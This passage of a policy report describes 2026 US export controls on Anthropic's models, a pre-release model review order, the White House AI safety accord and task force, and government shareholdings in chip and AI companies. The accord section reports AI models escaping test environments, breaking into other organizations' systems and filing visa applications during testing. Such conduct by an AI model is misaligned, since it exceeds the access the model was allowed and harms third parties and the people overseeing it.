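Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, complained to Lutnick about "the model's continued unavailability" in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), although some websites dated the models' return to that day.

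The Commerce Department first eased the order in a June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could now provide Mythos without a license to organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. More than 100 US institutions gained access, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Lutnick could change the list of organizations "at any time," and the restrictions on Fable stayed in place.

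On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models by letter. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic recorded in it: to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with officials on standards for releasing these and later models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to require a license again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments," as quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers had represented a customer suing over the order, objected that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and included no right to a hearing or appeal.

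Anthropic said in its own announcement that day that its new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier would also block harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the original order is harder to justify. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and offered staff and computing power for joint research. Fable returned on July 1, while Anthropic was still working with officials to restore Mythos to the rest of its Glasswing partners.

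### The legal basis of the letter

Commerce usually controls exports through published lists of products and technologies. An "is informed" letter lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a license for certain transactions, and the requirement takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter was much broader because it covered every foreign person.

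He cited two sources of authority. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, dates from a 2021 rule on military intelligence. It bars a company from exporting any item covered by the regulations if the company knows the item is meant for military-intelligence use in a listed country, such as China or Russia. Paragraph (b) also lets BIS require a license when the company knows of no such use but BIS finds an unacceptable risk of one.

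A dentist in Lyon who asks Fable about her accounts poses little risk of this kind. The government could reply that a Chinese agency might use a French account, and that a company unable to verify its users couldn't rule this out. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. But the law firm calls it unprecedented to impose a license requirement on every foreign person on these grounds, whatever the country or use.

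The second authority, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and deals with emerging technologies essential to national security. In the text published by LegalFix, it allows interim controls, such as telling a person that an export needs a license, so Congress clearly had letters like this one in mind. But the same sentence applies to technology that the government has identified under subsection (a), through a process that includes a public comment period. The House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process. Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. That may be a good answer for § 744.22, but it does not explain how the government identified the models under § 4817.

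The letter also relied on the deemed-export rule, 15 CFR 734.13(b), which treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. The rule clearly covers an engineer who hands secret chip designs to a foreign colleague, but it is much less clear that it covers someone typing a question into Fable.

### Control of weights, outputs and access

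Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might be controlling.

| What the government controls | Whom it affects | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Anyone abroad who receives a copy, and foreign employees who handle the weights | Strongest |
| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who get answers that help them make or use controlled items, such as some hacking tools | Arguable |
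| Any access to the running model | Every foreign user | Weakest |

Sending model weights abroad looks like an ordinary export because the weights are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the company's servers when customers use a model remotely, so export controls on weights would not have affected those customers. Such controls would mainly have shut out foreign staff, possibly including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

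The models' outputs are a more promising legal basis for the government. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer with instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But Commerce would have to specify the controlled items, and Lutnick named none in his letter. A rule about outputs would also not clearly justify barring foreign users from generating poems and spreadsheets. The government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was in dispute.

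The letter covered access, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model remotely probably doesn't "release" its technology, because the user never sees the weights or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. It had also said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

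The government's best reply relies on distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation would not turn ordinary use into a release. The distillation argument better supports restricting a customer who sends millions of suspicious queries than restricting all foreign nationals.

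Congress has also treated remote access as a gap in the law. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items covered by the export regulations. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. It suggests that many members thought a new law was necessary, but it doesn't prove that he lacked the power, since Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubts. If the bill became law, a similar order would be much easier to defend, although Commerce would still have to explain why the model was a controlled item.

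On the arguments so far, the government would probably have had trouble defending the ban on access by ordinary users. A narrower order limited to the models' weights would have been easier to defend.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

An Anthropic customer challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that it had a contractual right to use the model and that Commerce had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable was informational material, a category Congress has protected from some sanctions. Anthropic did not join the case.

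Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As a result, no court has decided whether remote use of a model can be an export. Legion might have been able to continue the case, because Commerce had expressly kept the option of reimposing the controls, but Legion had little to gain from paying for a long lawsuit over a model it could use again.

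At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, criticized the government's growing use of private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he didn't think that more regulation "equates to more national security." He also said that developers who don't cooperate with the voluntary review system President Trump set up on June 2 now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

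### How a nationality rule became an off switch

The order's terms restricted release and staffing but allowed Americans to keep using both models and Anthropic's American employees to keep training new ones. The order became a worldwide halt because Anthropic didn't know who its users were and faced criminal penalties if it guessed wrong.

Checking passports at sign-up would solve only part of the problem, because many people reach a model through another company's product. An American bank might give its staff, some of whom will be foreign, a tool that sends questions to Fable. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might also have to control software agents and internal systems that automatically pass requests to a restricted model. Anthropic would therefore depend on thousands of customers to check their own users' nationality. The June 26 letter avoided much of this problem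 by approving whole organizations, including their foreign employees.

Better sorting of users by nationality would make export-control orders less able to shut a model down for everyone, but it could also make such orders more common. In June, the government could not cut off foreigners without angering American businesses that used Fable, which gave it a reason to settle quickly. If developers could sort users within minutes, officials could restrict foreign access with little political backlash at home.

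The switch also worked because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the machines that ran the models. It would not have worked on copies like the Pentagon's, which Anthropic couldn't shut down, or on a model whose weights the developer had published.

### What it would take for such an order to fail

A company could ignore the letter, but its executives would risk prison on an untested legal theory. Going to court is safer but slower. The 2018 law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies, so the company would have to show that Commerce had acted outside its legal powers or violated the Constitution. It would also need a judge to suspend the order within days, because a model loses value quickly as competitors release new ones. Judges are often reluctant to suspend an order when the government cites national security.

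Anthropic could also have claimed retaliation, though this would probably have been harder to prove than in its case against the Pentagon. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon, but he didn't issue it, and Amazon's report gave Commerce a reason unrelated to the company's opinions.

The company also had strong commercial reasons to negotiate. It had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to go public. Its prospectus later warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A court victory in September would have been worth less to the company than a settlement in June. This is why an order with a weak legal basis can succeed if the government is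 willing to lift it before a judge rules.

The order may also have missed its purpose even though it took effect. Anthropic maintains that other models could do what Fable did in Amazon's tests. If so, a hostile intelligence service could have used one of those models during the 18 days, while people defending American and allied networks lost access to Mythos.

### Could the government have kept the models running?

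Export-control law gave Commerce no way to make Anthropic provide its models. A license permits a company to export something but doesn't oblige it to. Anthropic went further than the order required when it cut off its American customers too, and Lutnick could not have used the same law to make it restore their service.

An agency that needed Mythos would have had to rely on its contract or on a rated order under the Defense Production Act. A rated order would not necessarily have conflicted with the export controls if only Americans used the model. But it can take weeks, and it covers only a particular purchase, so it would not have restored public access to Fable.

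The government obtained some cooperation by offering to lift the ban. Anthropic made commitments on future models that went beyond the demands in the June 12 letter. Such pressure depends on the company wanting to sell its models. A developer that kept its strongest model for internal use would have less to lose from a ban on foreign access, though it could still lose the help of its foreign researchers.

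## Government review of models before release and the White House accord

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their strongest models before release. Officials have since added an accord on internal safety controls, a task force and a set of deadlines, though the whole arrangement is formally voluntary.

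The order was a change of course for Trump. His 2025 AI Action Plan had put few limits on developers, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, and he had set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In early May 2026, after Mythos had shown how good models were becoming at hacking, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee testing before deployment. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called this a recognition that large technology companies can't regulate themselves (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

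On May 21 Trump abandoned a stronger draft of the order. That draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the order he signed on June 2 allows 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the signed order an important step, Newsday reported. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had hastily dismantled in its first year.

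### The text of Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly concerns the defense of computer networks, but Section 3 deals with new models. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers for reviewing such models.

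The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting White House advisers and other officials. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for the tests and the framework. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, although its testing center, CAISI, already examines models.

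A developer that is still building a model can ask the government whether the model will be covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners," and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners' early access is meant to let organizations such as utilities and banks repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. For example, a company that finished a model on March 1 could give it to the government that day, to the partners on March 31 and to the public in May. It could also give the government only one week of access.

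The order gives nobody the power to block a release or demand changes if a test goes badly. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. But that disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves all the powers agencies have under other laws, including the export-control powers the Commerce Department used on June 12.

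Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) observed that broader AI safety wasn't the order's main focus. The cyber threshold could miss a model that is unremarkable at hacking but very helpful to someone designing a pathogen. The period of access is also counted back from a planned release, so it can't be set if a company keeps its strongest model for its own use. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part, that the review might be too short to find the risks, and that federal systems full of sensitive details about the best models would attract attackers.

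### Reviews in practice

Government testing of unreleased models began before the order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't provide for public reporting of results or include every frontier developer. In May 2026, several large technology companies agreed to share models with the government for national security reasons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. The Commerce Department has reviewed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

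In June, OpenAI went further and agreed to let officials screen the users of its new model. Unlike testing, screening lets officials keep a model from particular customers, which gives the government part of the decision over release. That month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic into a similar position by allowing Mythos to return only to organizations on a government list.

On August 4 the White House went over a draft of the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. It did not plan to publish the document, and only selected companies would know the details, according to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the meeting produced a finished voluntary framework, but that the secrecy annoyed smaller developers.

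The framework was still unpublished on October 13. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute also tests American models before release.

The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a review has delayed a model or led a company to change one. A company would also have reason to keep quiet about a delay, which might worry customers or investors. The best-documented changes did not result from reviews. OpenAI agreed to user screening before the framework existed, and Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable while it was trying to get the export controls lifted.

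### The September accord

By September, models had also caused trouble before release. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents too. OpenAI's included a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. A review in the last month before release would come too late to prevent such incidents.

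On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord's starting point is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

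Each company should set up four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three and oversees the fixes.

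This arrangement is much like the way American public companies control their financial reporting. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, however, a chief executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison, and a public oversight board inspects the auditors. The accord has no equivalent of either. Accountants can also check a company's figures against published accounting rules, but there is no settled standard for deciding whether a company has its models under control. An AI auditor, who is paid by the company being audited, will therefore have less to cite when the company disputes a finding.

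The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start," while presidential adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called the accord a start. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

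### The task force and its timetable

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, formerly of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic.

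The task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, a State Department spokesman said (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It told companies to report any rogue behavior by their models and fix it immediately. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

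On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, are to run a group on the accord. Michael is to build a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

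The administration's rival factions on AI seem to want different things from the companies. Sacks treated the accord as proof that the industry was already behaving responsibly, but two weeks later the task force's leaders were warning it about late reports and poor repairs. Michael's role is awkward for Anthropic because he wrote the Pentagon's case for excluding the company, and it would have to report its failures through a system he designed. He also knows its models better than most officials do, which is a practical reason to give him the job.

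On December 3 the task force met the six signatories and agreed on dates. The table is based on the White House statement as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
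| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to check. Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The promise about the board meeting is weaker than the others, because the companies only "will aim to" hold it, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If the committee meets on the last day of January, it may have little to review except a plan.

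### If a company misses a deadline

The accord contains no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it, and that Trump relied on what he called "tremendous self-policing." Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball notes that he left out the FTC, though its chairman joined the task force's leadership a few days later.

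The FTC could still become important because it can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when a company broke its published privacy policy. A developer that advertised its compliance with the accord while skipping the audit might face a similar case, but the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to customers. Investors might also sue a company that went public after claiming to have controls it didn't have. But these remedies apply only to deception, so a company that openly admitted it had missed a deadline would probably escape them.

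People harmed by a model could use the accord as evidence in court. If a company had promised outside audits and never commissioned any, a judge or jury might more easily conclude that it had been careless. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

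The government can also punish a company informally by buying from a competitor, delaying help with permits or using one of the legal powers that Order 14409 leaves intact.

### Is the review a license in practice?

Conner calls the review system "de facto" licensing. In a true licensing system, a company breaks the law if it acts without permission. Order 14409 creates no such offense. If a developer released a covered model without telling the NSA, officials would have to find another law to use in response.

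Officials have threatened developers that do not cooperate. A Pentagon official threatened export controls in October, three months after Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department gave uncooperative developers a similar warning. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the June shutdown might affect companies' compliance with the voluntary system, and a company deciding whether to refuse a review would take the shutdown into account.

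For a company with many business customers, a small chance of a ban could be worse than the certainty of a month's wait for review. A ban cuts customers off without warning, and nobody can tell them when it will end. A review happens before customers depend on the model, and the company can do its own final testing in the same weeks. Refusing review might make sense if only lost time mattered, because the June controls lasted 18 days, less than the 30 days a review can take, and a company that refuses may never face a ban.

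The threat is strongest against a company that sells access to its model from its own servers, has many foreign customers and wants federal contracts. Like the June order, it has less force against a developer that publishes its weights or keeps its model for internal use. The system may therefore put the most pressure on the developers that are already the easiest to supervise.

For companies that feel pressure to comply, the review works much like a license without the usual protections. A licensing law would normally set the standard a company had to meet, limit how long officials could take, and allow the company to challenge a refusal in court. Under the present system, an official who is still worried on day 30 can ask for another two weeks. The company may lawfully refuse, but it has to guess the consequences. It would also struggle to challenge the request in court, because complying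 is formally voluntary.

### Flexible cooperation and secret standards

Defenders of the system argue that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Biden's reporting duty applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so it could exclude a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking. The NSA can revise a classified threshold as soon as its testers learn something new, while Congress might need years to amend a statute. Trump himself argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily. Cooperation also gives officials access to a company's engineers, who may point out problems that regulations would not have required them to report.

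Companies also have a reason to join the review even if nobody threatens them, because the government has resources they lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in biological and nuclear defense among those that no private company can replicate. For example, the NSA may know which software flaws a foreign intelligence service is hunting for when a developer does not.

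Critics answer that secret standards invite favoritism. A start-up that can't read the framework doesn't know whether its next model will be covered, while the largest developers discussed a draft at the White House. If officials cleared one company's model in four days and held a competitor's similar model for the full 30, the competitor might never find out, and voters and Congress couldn't tell whether politics had played a part. Favoritism is easier to imagine when the government is fighting one developer in court and buying models from its competitors.

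There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and a foreign agency could learn which abilities worry the United States most. But these reasons don't apply to the procedure. The White House could publish who decides, how long each step takes, what a company may appeal and how many models it has reviewed, without revealing any questions. It could also let every developer above some size read the rest of the procedure under a confidentiality agreement. Officials would then have to explain departures from their own rules, as the critics want, which would reduce their flexibility a little.

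### Proposals for a power in law

In June, Amodei, whose company's models the government shut down that same month, called for a lawful power to block releases. Supporting such a power is consistent with objecting to the state stopping a dangerous model under a law written for shipments of goods and secret designs. A skeptic might argue that established developers may gain from a licensing law because they can afford to comply more easily than start-ups can. Congress could reduce that advantage by requiring permission only for the few models with the most dangerous abilities, whoever makes them.

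Other proposals would mostly require disclosure or testing. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would set up transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. H.R. 6356 would require some models to be evaluated before deployment. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's blueprint includes what it calls "reverse federalism," in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A duty to test would let officials see a model before release, but a company could report alarming results and release the model anyway unless the law also let someone stop it.

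None of these had become law by early December, and neither had the FRONTIER Act. Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made the House's earlier recommendations on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive."

A law that covered only public releases would miss part of the problem, since the incidents that led to the accord happened while companies were testing their models. To cover such incidents, Congress would have to let officials stop a training run or an internal test, and the officials would need to learn of the danger while the run or test was still under way. They would have to rely on the companies' own reports, or on inspectors inside the companies with enough expertise to recognize trouble.

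## Government shareholdings in AI and chip companies

A government that owns part of a company can share its profits and may get a say in its decisions, but how much say depends mostly on the terms attached to the shares. Since mid-2025 the Trump administration has announced about 30 deals for stakes in companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, and in 2026 it began to talk about stakes in frontier AI developers too. These deals depart from Washington's usual practice since the 1950s, which was to buy into companies only to rescue them and to sell its shares once the crisis passed (Harrell 2025, *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*).

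### What a shareholder can decide

An ordinary share gives its owner part of any dividend and a vote on matters such as the choice of directors, mergers and changes to the company's charter. Shareholders don't normally vote on products, so a government with 5 percent of an AI developer would have no formal say over which models it trains or releases. Once the company went public, the government would also get the same financial reports as everyone else. A board seat brings much better information, but a director has a legal duty to the company and can't freely pass its secrets to the government. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, and its holder gets no vote until they use it.

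Ordinary votes can be much weaker than a golden share's veto. Suppose the government owns 10 million of a chip company's 100 million shares and has promised to vote with the board, which wants to move the company's legal home to Ireland. If the other shareholders favor the move by 50 million votes to 40 million, it passes with or without the government's votes.

If the government instead owns one golden share, and the charter requires the government's consent to any move abroad, it can stop the company from moving to Ireland even if every other shareholder votes to go. But if the company pays a dividend of $1 a share, the government gets at most $1, while the 10 percent holding would have earned it $10 million.

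Even a passive state holding can protect a company's managers from its other owners if the government has promised to vote with the board. If the other shareholders had opposed the move by 48 million votes to 42 million, the government's 10 million would have carried it.

### Intel

The US government became a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel by changing the terms of funding it had already promised. Intel was still due $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, and $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. On August 22, 2025, the Commerce Department agreed to pay the $8.9 billion in return for up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company. The price averaged $20.47 a share, slightly below the market price.

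Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a securities filing, about 159 million of the shares sit in escrow until the Secure Enclave money arrives. If some of that money never comes, the government still gets half of the shares still in escrow without paying for them. The government could not sell any shares for the first year.

The government must vote its Intel shares for the board's nominees and proposals, unless a proposal would break the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government or its ability to meet its obligations. An administration could interpret damage to the relationship broadly. The government has no seat on the board, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025).

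The warrants probably restrict Intel more than the government's votes do. They let the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its chipmaking foundry business falls below 51 percent within five years. Intel can still sell the foundry, but if it did so when its shares stood at $50, the government could make about $7.2 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

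In exchange for the shares, the Commerce Department released Intel from most of its obligations under the earlier grant. It also gave up its rights to claw back money and share in profits, Notebookcheck reported. Harrell argues that this went against the spirit of the CHIPS Act, because the public had been promised factories and the government took shares instead. But the government was in a weaker position than Harrell suggests. Intel was in deep trouble and may not have been able to build the factories on time, and taking back the money would have hurt a company that officials wanted to save. Still, by becoming a passive shareholder, the government lost the ability to make its money depend on construction.

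The clearest case of government influence over Intel came before the government owned any shares. On August 7, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan went to see Trump, kept his job and agreed to the deal within about two weeks. Later decisions at Intel are hard to trace to the government's votes, most of which the agreement requires it to cast with the board. The stake has done very well as an investment and was worth tens of billions of dollars by the time of the CFR discussion.

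Intel warned investors that the US government's holding, combined with its power over laws and regulations, might deter partners from future deals. Foreign governments might also impose extra rules on a company partly owned by the US government, and Intel earned 76 percent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States.

### US Steel and MP Materials

The US government obtained its golden share in US Steel through a review of a foreign takeover. In 2025 Japan's Nippon Steel needed clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to buy the company. The committee can attach conditions to such purchases on national security grounds. The settlement gave the government a permanent veto over decisions such as moving the company's legal home abroad, cutting promised investments or relocating jobs. Trump personally holds the veto while he is president, and the Treasury and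 Commerce departments will hold it afterwards.

That September, US Steel told workers in Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would stop processing steel slabs. The government's share in the company is worth almost nothing as an investment, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told US Steel that the government would use it to block the plan, and the company reversed its decision.

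In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, in exchange for shares and warrants that could bring its holding to 15 percent. It apparently relied on Title III of the Defense Production Act. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main product and agreed to buy the magnets the company plans to make. If the market price fell to $60, the government would pay the other $50. The price guarantee and magnet purchases would make it hard for MP Materials to defy the Pentagon, even if the Pentagon had no shareholder votes.

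An AI developer could also give the government a golden share, with vetoes over, for example, a sale to foreign owners or the transfer of model weights abroad. China's government already holds small stakes with special rights in some technology companies. None of the main American proposals of 2026 includes such vetoes, and most are mainly about money.

### The 2026 proposals for AI developers

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). He said the aim was to "create almost a partnership with the American public," as quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Five days later he promised to meet 12 or 15 executives about it.

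Trump's cabinet had not settled what to do with the shares. Semafor's *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the federal investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments.

| Proposal | Size of stake | Votes | Latest known status |
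|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Undecided | Undecided | Early talks in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | No figure in the April plan; a reported 5% in July | Not specified | Very preliminary talks in July |
| Sanders's bill | A tax of 50% of equity | Yes, for a public commission | Introduced on June 18 |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | No figure | None proposed | Policy proposal published in June |

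OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been pitching the idea to the administration since early 2025. The company's published plan calls for a fund that gives every citizen a stake in growth from AI, but leaves policymakers and companies to work out "how to best seed the Fund," in a passage quoted by Moneywise. The fund could invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "early and exploratory."

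In early July the Financial Times reported a more definite offer, in which OpenAI proposed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would.

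Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own part of large AI companies and have a say in their decisions. The official summary of his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time tax, payable in shares, of 50 percent of the equity of any company with at least $200 million a year in AI receipts. Companies with other lines of business would have to split those off within 90 days. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list supplied by Congress. The commission would vote the shares and could try to block decisions that hurt the public. In an earlier op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also called for equal representation on company boards, which the summary doesn't mention.

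The tax might not give the public half of each company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critique of the bill, points out that companies would have to pay in newly issued shares. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 more, the commission would own 50 out of 150, or a third. The company would have to issue 100 new shares for the commission to own half. An owner of half the votes can block any proposal that needs a majority, but an owner of a third needs other shareholders' votes to do so.

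Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and proposes paying out 5 percent of it every year, enough for more than $1,000 per person. But fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so the fund might have to raise the money by selling about 5 percent of its shares each year. After ten years it would have sold 40 percent of them, reducing a one-third holding to about a fifth and shrinking its voting power accordingly.

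David Sacks called Sanders' proposal for government equity in AI companies a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass, it lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027.

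Sanders's summary lists Anthropic among the supporters of a sovereign wealth fund, which overstates the company's position. The summary links to a document listing ideas that Anthropic says "don't necessarily represent" its policies. The company's framework, Anthropic (2026), supports investment accounts for all Americans that could hold equity in AI companies. It mentions sovereign wealth funds only as a possibility if unemployment rises beyond historical peaks, and states that the company is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that case. A person familiar with the matter said in June that Anthropic wasn't in talks about giving the government shares. The framework doesn't commit the company to giving any, so its support for public ownership has so far cost it much less than OpenAI's offer would cost OpenAI.

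### Are the stakes legal?

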